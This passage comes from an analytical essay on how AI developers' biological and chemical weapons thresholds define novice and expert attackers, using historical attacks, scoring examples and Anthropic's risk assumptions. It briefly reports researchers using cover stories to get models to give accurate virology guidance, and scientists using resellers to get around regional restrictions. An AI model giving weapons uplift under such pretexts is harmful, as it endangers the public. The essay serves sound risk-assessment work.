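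Official assessments have adopted the idea that hands-on knowledge is a barrier. In *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, a report for the US intelligence community, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) called hands-on knowledge a critical component of turning AI's suggestions into results. They thought AI was highly unlikely to give an unskilled person dramatic capabilities. In early 2024, when they wrote the report, they considered chatbots about as useful as a web search in some circumstances, and they recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

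### The argument that words are enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue against this consensus. They claim that many safety assessments have underestimated AI models by assuming that a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. An assessor who assumes this can judge a model harmless even if it answers every question correctly, because the user would supposedly lack the skill to act on the answers.

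They define tacit knowledge as knowledge useful to a technical project that people cannot easily put into words, so anything that someone does put into words is no longer tacit. They then break a project down into "elements of success", which include obtaining materials and carrying out technical procedures, and ask whether a language model could describe each one. They argue that if a model can describe them all, no tacit knowledge remains to stop the user.

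Brent and McKelvey support this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who set off a large bomb in Oslo in 2011, killing eight people. He had no scientific training, learned what he needed from the internet, and built the bomb alone. He also kept detailed notes, partly as a record and partly as a manual for other extremists. The notes described unexpected problems and how he had solved them, and advised against starting a difficult stage when tired or hungry. Brent and McKelvey say that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory work people do with animal viruses. They reason that if an untrained man could build the bomb with a search engine, someone like him could do the easier virus work with an AI model. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* gives a fuller account of how they use the case.

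They also tested the second half of this reasoning in long conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a demanding virology task relevant to producing dangerous viruses. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance through the task. They found that plausible cover stories could get the models to help, and they expect similar guidance to work for other viruses. Those models are now several generations old, so if the argument was right about them, it is stronger today.

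In an earlier version of the paper, Brent and McKelvey wrote that existing tests also miss how much AI can help people who are already skilled. They want tests based on the elements of success, but warn that it may already be too late to introduce them.

The conversations are evidence about the quality of the instructions, but they can't establish how many beginners would succeed by following them, which is what the two sides disagree about. On that question, Brent and McKelvey rely mostly on the Norwegian's case.

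### Does a bomb-maker's success carry over to biology?

The Norwegian case is a single success, which is enough to refute the strongest version of the opposing view, that nobody can do complex and dangerous technical work without formal training or a teacher. But it can't show how often such people succeed. If he was the only one of a hundred similar people who would have managed it, we would see the same evidence, because the other ninety-nine would have given up without publishing their notes. The success rate matters for thresholds such as OpenAI's, which leave unclear how many novices a model has to enable.

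The comparison of complexity is also doubtful. A long process whose stages all tolerate mistakes can be easier for a beginner than a short one with a single stage that doesn't. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, explains why work with living material might tolerate fewer mistakes. A trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, but in biology it may be alive and can multiply until it ruins the work. Olvera argues that a beginner might not understand the cause for weeks, if ever.

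Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing under supervision. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts at one of the most basic bench tasks. When written instructions say to do something "gently", students have to discover how gently for each material. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was slightly exaggerated. In their experience, most of the material is fairly robust, ordinary coordination is enough to handle it, and first-year chemistry students learn to spot common measurement errors. Both could be right about different tasks, in which case we can't determine how much skill an attacker needs from a general statement about "biology".

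Ouagrham-Gormley would add that producing a biological agent is only one stage of making a weapon, and that each stage needs different skills. The Norwegian completed every stage of his own project, but a biological project might require a wider range of skills.

Brent and McKelvey have a good reply to part of this. An AI model can answer questions, which the Soviet factory's documents could not. A user can describe a failure, or send a photograph of it, and get advice that fits the local equipment. This is closer to the help of the visiting experts who rescued the factory than to the instructions that had failed there. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that beginners can't tell good advice from bad, and that recent experiments have found critical errors in what models write. This objection will weaken as models make fewer errors. She also objects that even perfect advice doesn't give anyone manual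 skill, and fewer errors won't weaken that objection.

The Norwegian's notes fit her view rather well. He made choices that the instructions left open, got things wrong, and tried again, which is how MacKenzie and Spinardi say people acquire tacit knowledge without a teacher. So his case is much better evidence that an attacker can succeed without a degree than that an attacker can succeed without hands-on skill. He seems to have acquired the skill as he went along, which required time and persistence.

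### Could any evidence count against tacit knowledge?

An obvious objection to this reading of the Norwegian case is that a believer in tacit knowledge can account for any result, by saying that an untrained person who failed lacked it and one who succeeded must have picked it up along the way. A theory that fits both results does not explain either. The more forms of tacit knowledge its supporters recognise, including unconscious habits and the culture of an organisation, the easier it is to find a missing one after any failure.

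Brent and McKelvey's definition has the opposite fault, because under it a skill stops being tacit as soon as a model describes it, even if nobody who reads the description gets better at the task. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to such definitions, which reduce tacit knowledge to tips that someone could have written down. They are common in AI testing. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, counts knowing how to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment as a type of tacit knowledge that its questions can test. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge. A model that scores well can probably pass it on, but its score is not evidence about somatic or collective tacit knowledge.

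Both sides can avoid the problem by making a prediction about people, such as that beginners with excellent guidance but no practice will succeed at a given task much less often than practised workers in the same number of weeks. The Soviet factory supports such a prediction, because the recipients had the documents for some time before the experts arrived. The Norwegian case counts against a very strict version of it. Laboratory trials can test it directly by giving real bench work to novices, some with an AI model and some without.

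The prediction has to include how many weeks an attacker has. If Dennis is right that a lack of tacit knowledge mainly slows people down, an attacker with two years may overcome a barrier that would stop one with two months. None of the six companies' current definitions gives a length of time, so an assessor who accepts all of Ouagrham-Gormley's findings still would not know whether to expect a "novice" to fail.

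### What education can tell an assessor

The two sides disagree about how much a model can teach, but neither gives an assessor much reason to treat a degree as a measure of practical skill. Brent and McKelvey's main example is a man who succeeded with no relevant education, while Ouagrham-Gormley's is a factory full of qualified people who failed for years.

A degree is still some evidence of practical skill, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with biology doctorates can complete a certain bench task without help, as can 70 of 100 experienced technicians without degrees and nobody in a random sample of the public. Learning that someone has a biology doctorate then raises the estimated chance that she can do the task from about zero to 60%. But the kind of doctorate also matters. If 30 of the 100 doctorates are computational and only 3 of those 30 people can do the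 task, then 57 of the 70 people with experimental doctorates can. Learning which kind she has changes the estimate from 60% to 10% if it is computational, or to 81% if it is experimental. An assessor who went by doctorates alone would also rank the technicians last, although only the experimental scientists are more likely to succeed.

How well a degree indicates practical skill depends on the field. Surgeons train through years of supervised operating, so their qualification is decent evidence of manual skill. An experimental doctorate is similar evidence of skill in the techniques the student used. A computational doctorate or a mathematics degree may involve no laboratory work. The age of a degree also matters because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, skills decay without practice, whereas a degree does not expire.

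Which evidence is better also depends on the task. For design work on a computer or on paper, the modeller's education is probably the best evidence, as the example of the three physicists at Livermore suggests. For delicate manual work, the technician's ten years of experience are much better evidence, provided the task resembles their earlier work. For a task that a machine now performs, neither may matter much, and the assessor should ask who has access to the machine.

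Mistaking a degree for practical skill could change a model's rating. If a model taught the modeller the bench work needed to make a known weapon, an assessor using Microsoft's levels could record this as some assistance to an expert and rate the model only Medium. But the modeller may have been no better at bench work than a medium-skilled STEM graduate, and meaningful uplift to that graduate would make the model High risk.

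The two theories also disagree about who would gain most from an AI model that explains things well. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, it should often be the technician, who has hands-on skill but lacks some of the theory that the AI model can supply. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the modeller could gain just as much, because most of what the modeller lacks is guidance that the AI model can put into words. On Ouagrham-Gormley's view, the AI model could bring the technician closest to being able to make a weapon, even though a ranking by education would put the technician furthest away.

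## Can novice and expert be placed on a single scale?

An assessor who ranks people by education puts the modeller far ahead of the technician, and one who ranks them by bench skill does the reverse. The words "novice" and "expert" make this disagreement easy to miss because they sound like opposite ends of one scale. Microsoft's low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert levels explicitly form such a scale. If abilities do fall along one scale, a company only has to decide where to divide it. Otherwise, two careful assessors can put the same person on different sides of the division without either making a mistake.

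### What a single scale requires

A single scale of ability has to rank any two actors, and the ranking has to hold from one task to the next. Height has both properties. Of any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height, and the answer doesn't change with the task.

When an ability combines several skills, it may be impossible to rank everyone on a single scale. Suppose a hotel must choose between Ana, who speaks fluent French and a little German, and Ben, who speaks fluent German and a little French. The better choice depends on which guests are coming. An applicant fluent in both languages would rank above both of them, whoever the guests are. Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked.

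Having no ranking is different from being equal. If Ana and Ben were equal, a few more French lessons would put Ana ahead. But the lessons would not do that, because she would still be the worse choice for a group of Germans.

In a partial order, one actor ranks above another only if it is at least as strong in every ingredient and stronger in at least one. The technician therefore ranks above a trainee who has the same schooling and money but only one year of practice. Neither the technician nor the modeller ranks above the other, because each is stronger in at least one ingredient.

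Every extra ingredient makes a definite ranking less likely, because one person must score at least as high as the other on all of them. Suppose assessors score each ingredient from 0 to 4, every score is equally common, and scores on different ingredients are independent. On a single ingredient, the first of two people scores at least as high as the second in 15 of the 25 possible combinations, or 60%. For three ingredients, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The second person has the same chance of matching or beating the first, so after a small correction for identical scores, assessors could rank about 42% of pairs. They could rank 68% with two ingredients, but only 9% with all six that appear in tier labels. Six ingredients are a lot to combine into one scale, even though real ingredients tend to go together, which improves these figures.

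### Scoring the three test cases

An assessor who needs a ranking can force one by adding up scores. In an invented example, the modeller scores 4 for education, 1 for hands-on skill and 1 for resources. The technician scores 1, 4 and 1, and the funded team scores 2, 1 and 4. Each case is weaker than each of the others in at least one area. The table gives the results of six ways of combining the scores.

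| Rule | Modeller | Technician | Funded team | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, with equal weights | 6 | 6 | 7 | Funded team |
| Add, with hands-on skill counted double | 7 | 10 | 8 | Technician |
| Add, with education counted double | 10 | 7 | 9 | Modeller |
| Add, with resources counted double | 7 | 7 | 11 | Funded team |
| Multiply | 4 | 4 | 8 | Funded team |
| Let the weakest factor decide | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

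Each of the three ranks first under at least one scoring rule, although nothing about them has changed. The technician's 10, for example, is the sum of 1 for education, 8 for hands-on skill (a score of 4, counted twice) and 1 for resources.

If education has weight *e*, hands-on skill *h* and resources *r*, the modeller's total is 4*e* + *h* + *r* and the technician's is *e* + 4*h* + *r*. The difference is 3(*e* − *h*), so the modeller is ahead whenever education has more weight than hands-on skill. Which weight should be larger depends on the task, so more facts about the two people would not settle it.

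Equal weights make one step of schooling worth exactly one step of practice. The scores also make going from 0 to 1 count as much as going from 3 to 4, which is doubtful for bench work because the difference between no practice and some practice could easily be larger than the difference between eight years and ten.

### When money can replace skill

Adding the scores assumes that plenty of one factor can make up for a shortage of another. Taking the lowest score as the overall score assumes that every factor is indispensable. Most projects involve both kinds of factor. A family moving house can pay a removal firm or ask friends to carry the boxes, so money and friends are substitutes, but neither helps if nobody has the key to the new house.

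The funded team could spend money to hire skilled people. If it can exchange one point of resources for one point of hands-on skill, its scores go from 2, 1 and 4 to 2, 2 and 3. The total is still 7, but the weakest score rises from 1 to 2, which breaks the three-way tie and ranks the team first. The modeller and the technician have almost nothing to exchange.

A biotechnology company exchanges money for skill whenever it hires. This is much harder for people planning an attack, because they need someone who is willing or can be deceived, and anyone they approach might go to the police. Some skills are also too scarce to buy. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic assumes that even a team with millions of dollars cannot easily recruit one of the world's leading specialists. Time can replace skill too, as it did for the Norwegian attacker, who learned as he went along.

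An AI model is another possible substitute. Two assessors who agree about the people and the model could still report substantial uplift or none, depending on how they combine the scores. Suppose a model explains things so well that everyone who uses it works as if they had at least 3 for education. With equal weights, the technician's total rises from 6 to 8 and the team's from 7 to 8, while the modeller gains nothing. If the lowest score sets the overall rating, nobody gains, because all three still score 1 on another factor.

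Anthropic's security staff had to choose between multiplying and adding components when they built a risk score for people who misuse its models in cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain that the traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. They add their components instead, because multiplying would give a zero to an inexperienced user who accidentally made a working attack tool and meant no harm, and defenders would want to know about that case. They acknowledge the disadvantage that their scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

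Adding scores is reasonable for deciding which accounts to investigate. Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly concern whether people would succeed, so a rule that treats one missing requirement as failure fits them better. If the modeller had no hands-on skill, adding would give 5 points, only one fewer than before, whereas multiplying would give zero.

### Three past attackers

Few groups outside governments have tried to use biological weapons, but three well-known cases had very different mixtures of people and means.

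| Case | People | Means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–1995 | Biological programme led by a man with doctoral training in virology; another senior member was a medical doctor | Millions of dollars and the cult's own production sites | No known human harm from biological attacks; 20 deaths and thousands of people ill from chemical attacks |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | According to the FBI, one specialist | His employer's laboratory | 5 deaths and 17 other people ill |
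| Rajneeshee poisoning, Oregon, 1984 | About a dozen people, including a nurse practitioner | A commune's medical laboratory | 751 people ill, no deaths |

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied how it developed weapons, and their team interviewed former members. On the invented scale, the cult's biological programme might get 4 for education, 1 for hands-on skill with bacteria and 4 for resources. These scores are at least as high as those of the modeller and the funded team on every ingredient, so any set of weights ranks the programme at least level with them. Yet the cult repeatedly tried to harm people with biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, never did. Of the rules in the table, only the one that uses the weakest ingredient alone would have ranked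 the programme as low as its results warranted.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, thought the programme lacked practice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The head of the programme had trained on viruses and had little experience with the bacteria he was using. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* makes the same point and calls what was missing tacit knowledge. An assessor who recorded only "doctoral-level biologist" would have missed this lack of hands-on experience.

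The same cult, with the same leader and money, killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. Danzig thought that trained people could work from instructions more easily in chemistry than in biology, and money also bought more of what the chemical programme needed. Whether the cult was a capable attacker therefore depends on the weapon. OpenAI's High threshold groups known biological and chemical threats together, but Aum succeeded only with chemical weapons.

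Lack of skill was probably not the only reason for the biological failures. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the guru, and police activity led the cult to shelve its programmes several times. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks the failures had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. None of the six ingredients covers how well a group is run, although Ouagrham-Gormley would rank it near the top.

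The anthrax letters are close to the opposite case. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army research institute, sent them, and the department announced when it closed the case that he had acted alone. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years, and investigators thought that very few researchers in the country could make the material in the letters. They ruled out everyone else with access to its source, partly because those people lacked the ability or the opportunity. If the investigators were right, the attacks required both skill and access.

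No court tested this conclusion, because Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee behind that finding did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. If someone else sent the letters, the case might be weak evidence of what a lone specialist can do.

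On the FBI's account, Ivins would score 4 for education and 4 for hands-on skill, but his score for resources depends on what the assessor counts. It might be 1 if only his own money counts, but would be 4 if his employer's laboratory, which he could use alone at night, also counts. If the lowest score sets the overall level, this choice determines whether he ranks level with the modeller or at the top of the scale. It would also affect whether he is one of Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors". He doesn't clearly fit any of Meta's descriptions, which cover small cells of low or moderate skill and well-resourced groups of high skill, but not a single highly skilled person.

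The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, had settled on a ranch in Oregon. Some of the commune's leaders contaminated food in restaurants to keep local voters at home during a county election. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* reports that 751 people fell ill. Forty-five of them needed hospital treatment, and the commune's candidates did not win the election.

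The Rajneeshees, with modest skill and a clinic's laboratory, made more people ill than Aum's biological programme or the anthrax letters did. Ranked by deaths from biological agents, the anthrax letters come first and the other two tie at zero. If chemical attacks also count, Aum comes first. The Rajneeshees had also chosen an easier task. They were trying to make people ill for a few days, while Aum was trying to kill on a huge scale, so their record doesn't suggest that they could have done what Aum failed to do.

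Larger collections of cases support the same conclusion. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state groups or individuals pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those involved a biological agent. The vast majority of the ideologically motivated actors had little technical ability or experience, including those whose attacks succeeded. Sophisticated biological work was extremely rare, and only criminals with inside access did it.

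This more likely means that unskilled people succeed when they choose easy attacks than that skill hardly matters. The records therefore reflect people's choices as well as their abilities. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about what terrorists can do than successful attacks do. The database also includes only publicly known cases, so it could easily be missing a competent group that governments kept secret or never found.

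### Skill and risk among people who misuse AI

Cyberattacks provide much more data. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

The more skilled accounts scored only slightly higher on everything else, which suggests that skill is not the main thing separating dangerous actors from the rest. The correlation between technical sophistication and the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill alone therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed. The number of attack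 techniques an actor used was an equally weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

They conclude that orchestration, meaning how well someone sets up an AI agent to carry out many stages of an attack by itself, now separates low-risk from high-risk actors. Their main example is a group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because it had built a system in which the AI model chose and carried out many of the steps with little human help.

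The evidence that skill is a poor guide is stronger than the evidence for orchestration, which depends heavily on this one group. Across all 832 accounts, the best marker of high risk was using AI to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already entered. The 54 actors who did this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for everyone. Setting up an AI agent well is arguably also a technical skill, though an unfamiliar one that an assessor might not recognise.

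The weak correlation may also be partly due to how the accounts were selected. Anthropic had banned all of them, and the study included only those with enough detail to classify. If investigators notice accounts because the owner is unusually skilled or the activity is unusually harmful, accounts with neither feature never enter the data, and skill and harm will look less related than they are among all attackers. So 0.28 may be too low for attackers in general. It also describes hacking, where an AI agent can do the work itself, whereas in biology a person or machine still has to do the bench work.

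Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) went further and stated that the sophistication of a cyberattack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. A political activist, several criminals and a state spy had each run multi-victim campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If that is right, an assessor can no longer infer from an expert-looking attack that the attacker is an expert.

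The same publication describes five biology cases that raise a different problem for the scale. A high score on every ingredient would show that the people involved were capable, but not whether they were threats. They were working scientists, several at state-supported institutions, who had used resellers or other disguises to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Most would score high on education, and probably on hands-on skill and resources too. But Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and says that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in technical research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

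Skill even makes intent harder to see. Anthropic's investigators treat an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign of low sophistication, because a more capable person would hide it. In two of the five cases, the company's automatic filter largely did not hinder the research. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known catastrophic weapons, and these scientists were studying novel compounds. A developer that designs its safeguards for one end of the scale may have few for the other.

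### The case for keeping one scale

The best argument for a single scale is that the ingredients usually increase together. Someone who starts a career in experimental biology gains education, practice, colleagues and access to equipment at roughly the same time. Suppose a school leaver scores 0, 0 and 0, an undergraduate 2, 1 and 1, a doctoral student 3, 3 and 2, and the head of a laboratory 4, 4 and 4. Every rule in the table ranks these four in the same order. The modeller, the technician and the funded team are harder to rank because they were deliberately given uneven scores, and an assessor might meet many ordinary biologists before meeting one of them.

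Simple labels are also easy to use. A company can put "novice" in a one-sentence threshold, the public can roughly understand it, and staff can apply it without first debating how to weight different factors. Schools average marks across subjects for the same reason, even though a pupil can be excellent at music and poor at physics. Rating several factors separately would better describe people with uneven abilities, but someone would still have to decide what each combination of ratings means.

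Defenders of a single scale can also answer the objection about partial orders by ranking people on results instead of on the components of expertise. For any one task, with a fixed amount of time and money, each actor has some chance of success, and those chances can be ranked. Suppose the modeller has a 50% chance of completing a particular design task on a computer and the technician has a 5% chance, while their chances on a particular bench task are 5% and 60%. The two tasks rank them in opposite orders, so this method produces a separate scale for each task, and "expert" has to mean expert at a particular task.

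The defence of a single scale is strongest at the two ends. Someone who scores 4 for everything is at least as capable as all three test cases under any sensible rule, and someone who scores 0 for everything is at most as capable. Between the ends, the ranking depends on weights that no company has published. Assessors use the scale most in this middle region, where it is least reliable, because the thresholds for known weapons are set there, at a "basic relevant technical background" or an undergraduate degree.

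People who plan attacks may also be atypical of the population they come from. Aum's leaders had degrees and money but not the relevant practice, and the Norwegian attacker had time and persistence but no scientific training. A rule that works for most graduates could still misjudge the few who would attempt an attack.

AI models are likely to make uneven expertise more common, such as strong theoretical knowledge with little practical skill. The two used to go together partly because people learned both in the same places, such as university laboratories. Someone using a good model at home can now get explanations that would once have required years of study, without gaining any laboratory practice. Even if a single scale described biologists well in 2020, it will probably describe AI users less well.

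## How does the wording become assumptions in a threat model?

Estimating risk requires a more specific description of the actor than most thresholds give. To estimate how many people with a "basic technical background" would succeed, an assessor must decide how much money they have, how long they will keep trying, and what they could have found without the model. Anthropic has published two sets of these assumptions about roughly the same people, nine months apart, and they differ enough to change the estimate.

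### Two lists of assumptions

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic set a threshold at significant help to people with basic STEM backgrounds. According to an appendix, assessors were to compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. Assessors were to assume that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

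Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is the first of a series of reports that the company expects to publish every three to six months. The assumptions in its section on known chemical and biological weapons are spread over several pages.

| Assumption | Policy, May 2025 | Risk Report, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds | Individuals or small groups, also called "novices" and "non-experts" | Reworded |
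| Expertise at the start | None that is specialised | None, judging by "non-experts" | Roughly the same |
| Money | "Funding", no amount | "Limited" or "relatively modest" resources | Changed |
| Time | Up to one year | On the order of months | Changed |
| Use of the model | Full access | Dozens of queries over weeks or months | Added |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | The public internet as it is now | Changed |
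| Motive | Not stated | Mass murder, for various reasons | Added |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known chemical and biological, with pandemic threats first | Narrowed |
| Equipment | Not stated | Not stated | Still missing |
| Hands-on skill | Not stated | Not stated | Still missing |

Some of these differences arise because the documents have different purposes. The 2025 appendix set conditions for a comparison, while the Risk Report describes how Anthropic expects real attackers to behave. Anthropic doesn't say that the Risk Report's list replaces the 2025 one. But its current policy no longer includes the 2025 assumptions, so a reader who wants to know what the threshold means in practice will probably turn to the Risk Report.

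The change in money could matter most. An assessor who assumes attackers have funding doesn't have to consider whether they could afford a laboratory. With "modest resources", some people who could follow every instruction would still fail because they couldn't pay for what they needed. Suppose that 10 in 100 funded people would succeed without the model and 25 in 100 with it. If only one in five people could find the money, those figures would fall to 2 and 5 in 100, and the uplift would fall from 15 percentage points to 3, even though the model is exactly as helpful as before.

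The funded team, with five science graduates, a million dollars and a year, fits the 2025 list almost perfectly. It fits the 2026 list less well, because most people would not call a million dollars a modest resource. The technician has little money, which fits the 2026 list, but ten years of laboratory work may be too much experience for a "non-expert".

The baseline changed too, though perhaps less than it appears from the table. In 2025, Anthropic admitted in a footnote that comparing with 2023 was hard in practice. Volunteers in a trial can't search the 2023 internet, for example. The company kept the date because it wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models created. The 2026 wording comes from a sentence about why AI is dangerous, which says a capable model could offer help well beyond what is "currently available on the public internet". Anthropic may not have meant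 this as a rule for measurement. If it did, the result would depend on whether the public internet includes other companies' free chatbots, which Anthropic does not specify.

The Risk Report partly makes up for this by giving two assessments. One covers the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose, and the other covers the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A moving baseline could hide a growing danger in the first assessment, but less easily in the second.

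The number of queries is a new factor in 2026. Anthropic reasons that making a biological weapon is complex and takes months, so a non-expert would need substantial, persistent guidance. It therefore focuses on preventing sustained help. It acknowledges that a non-expert might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short exchanges gave people much uplift.

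The assumption of "dozens of queries" depends heavily on the one about expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, the blogger thezvi objects that an attacker might lack only one or a few things, which a single exchange could supply. That seems unlikely for a beginner, who lacks nearly everything, so "dozens of queries" is a reasonable guess in that case. The objection is more plausible for someone like the technician, who may need a piece of theory explained once, and for whom the guess could be badly wrong.

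Anthropic's models did well on the company's tests, but it found it hard to say how much the models would help someone carry out a project over several months. It cites "uncertainty about threat actor characteristics and skill levels", disagreement among experts about the importance of tacit knowledge, and researchers' need to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

Anthropic was unsure whom its own threshold described, so it was cautious. In February, it said that its more capable models might already meet the threshold for known weapons, and it kept them under stronger protections without settling whether they did. By September, it was treating several models as able to give this kind of help, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment. The missing details no longer determine whether those models get stronger safeguards,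 but they still affect any estimate of the remaining danger.

### Time is worth little to someone who gives up

How much more people can achieve in a year than in "months" depends on what they do after they fail. Suppose that one attempt at a difficult stage takes two months and has a 20% chance of success. Someone who keeps trying can make two attempts in four months, with a 36% chance of at least one success, or six attempts in a year, with a 74% chance.

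Now suppose that half of the people who fail give up after each failed attempt. The chance of success is 28% with four months and 33% with a year. The longer deadline adds only five percentage points, whereas it doubles the success rate of people who never give up.

| | Four months | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives up | 36% | 74% |
| Half give up after each failure | 28% | 33% |

These figures assume that every attempt is equally likely to work. The Norwegian bomb-maker learned from his mistakes, so his later attempts were probably more likely to work than his first. Someone who can't tell what went wrong may make the same mistake six times. A model that can explain why an attempt failed would help such a person correct the mistake, and might also stop some people from giving up.

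In 2025, Anthropic assumed that the threat actor had time but didn't mention persistence. Its 2026 assumptions imply persistence, because they describe a person who asks dozens of questions over several months. Such people are presumably more likely to succeed than the average science graduate, but there are far fewer of them, so an assessor who uses their success rate shouldn't multiply it by the number of all science graduates.

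### From types of people to expected deaths

Anthropic's Risk Report cites a model from GovAI to support its claim that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack. The model, from Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), is meant to convert the results of AI tests into an estimate of deaths. It covers only an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. State programmes and agents such as anthrax would need separate models.

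Righetti's model has six parameters. The table gives his central estimates. An arrow shows how an estimate changes if AI systems become good enough at teaching laboratory skills and planning attacks, assuming no further safeguards.

| Parameter | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in STEM | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
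| Share still caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The definition of the actor affects the first four rows. Once an attack has taken place, the calculation is the same whoever was responsible. "Others" includes only 200 million people, presumably because the model, as Righetti describes it, starts from people with the relevant resources.

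His evidence included past cases of bioterrorism, a forecasting survey, and interviews with experts in biology and biosecurity. Where he found no precedent in bioterrorism, he looked for comparable events in other fields. A laboratory trial could directly measure only the second row. The AI scenario is based on an imagined trial result in which a model enables another 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The scenario also assumes that a panel of experts would rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The figures for people with doctorates and people without degrees are further estimates of how much the same AI systems would help them.

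In this scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all with no deaths and a few catastrophic. If AI could also help people discover new dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be 50,000 a year. Righetti values the extra harm from the first scenario at about $100 billion a year and argues that it would count as severe under OpenAI's framework.

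Righetti's central estimates make an epidemic about seven times as likely with AI, but the uncertainty is larger than this effect. His 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than 80. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. With AI, their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement is some reassurance, but it is weaker evidence than eleven separate estimates would have been, because they had seen Righetti's analysis.

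The label on the "caught or stopped" row may be reversed. As written, biologists with doctorates get caught twice as often as everyone else. If the figures are the shares who get through, the rounded inputs give a 1.4% annual chance in the AI scenario, fairly close to Righetti's 1.0%. If the label is correct, they give 2.4%. Neither figure would match his exactly, because his results come from simulations.

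Multiplying the other three rows gives the number of capable people who would try each year. For people with doctorates who don't have AI, this is 150,000 × 20% × 0.3 per million, or 0.009.

| Capable people who would try, per year | Doctorates | STEM graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI help | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| With the AI help | 0.018 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.190 |

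Without AI, laboratory biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but about half of these attempts. With AI, their share of attempts falls to 9%, even though twice as many of them are capable, because graduates account for 69%. These figures quantify the "major increase in accessibility" that worried OpenAI in 2023.

The table also shows how much of the increase that AI causes would fall within the novice tier under different definitions. The tier covers 73% of the increase if a novice is someone with a STEM degree and no more, and 95% if it includes everyone without a laboratory doctorate. It covers only 22% if a novice is someone with no technical training at all, which is how a reader might take Fortune's description. Even a perfect trial that used this last definition could miss most of the increase.

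Adding more people to a tier doesn't always add much risk. With the AI help, about 2.2 million graduates could make the virus, and so could 2 million of the others. Including the others nearly doubles the number of capable people but adds only 30% to the attempts, because Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try.

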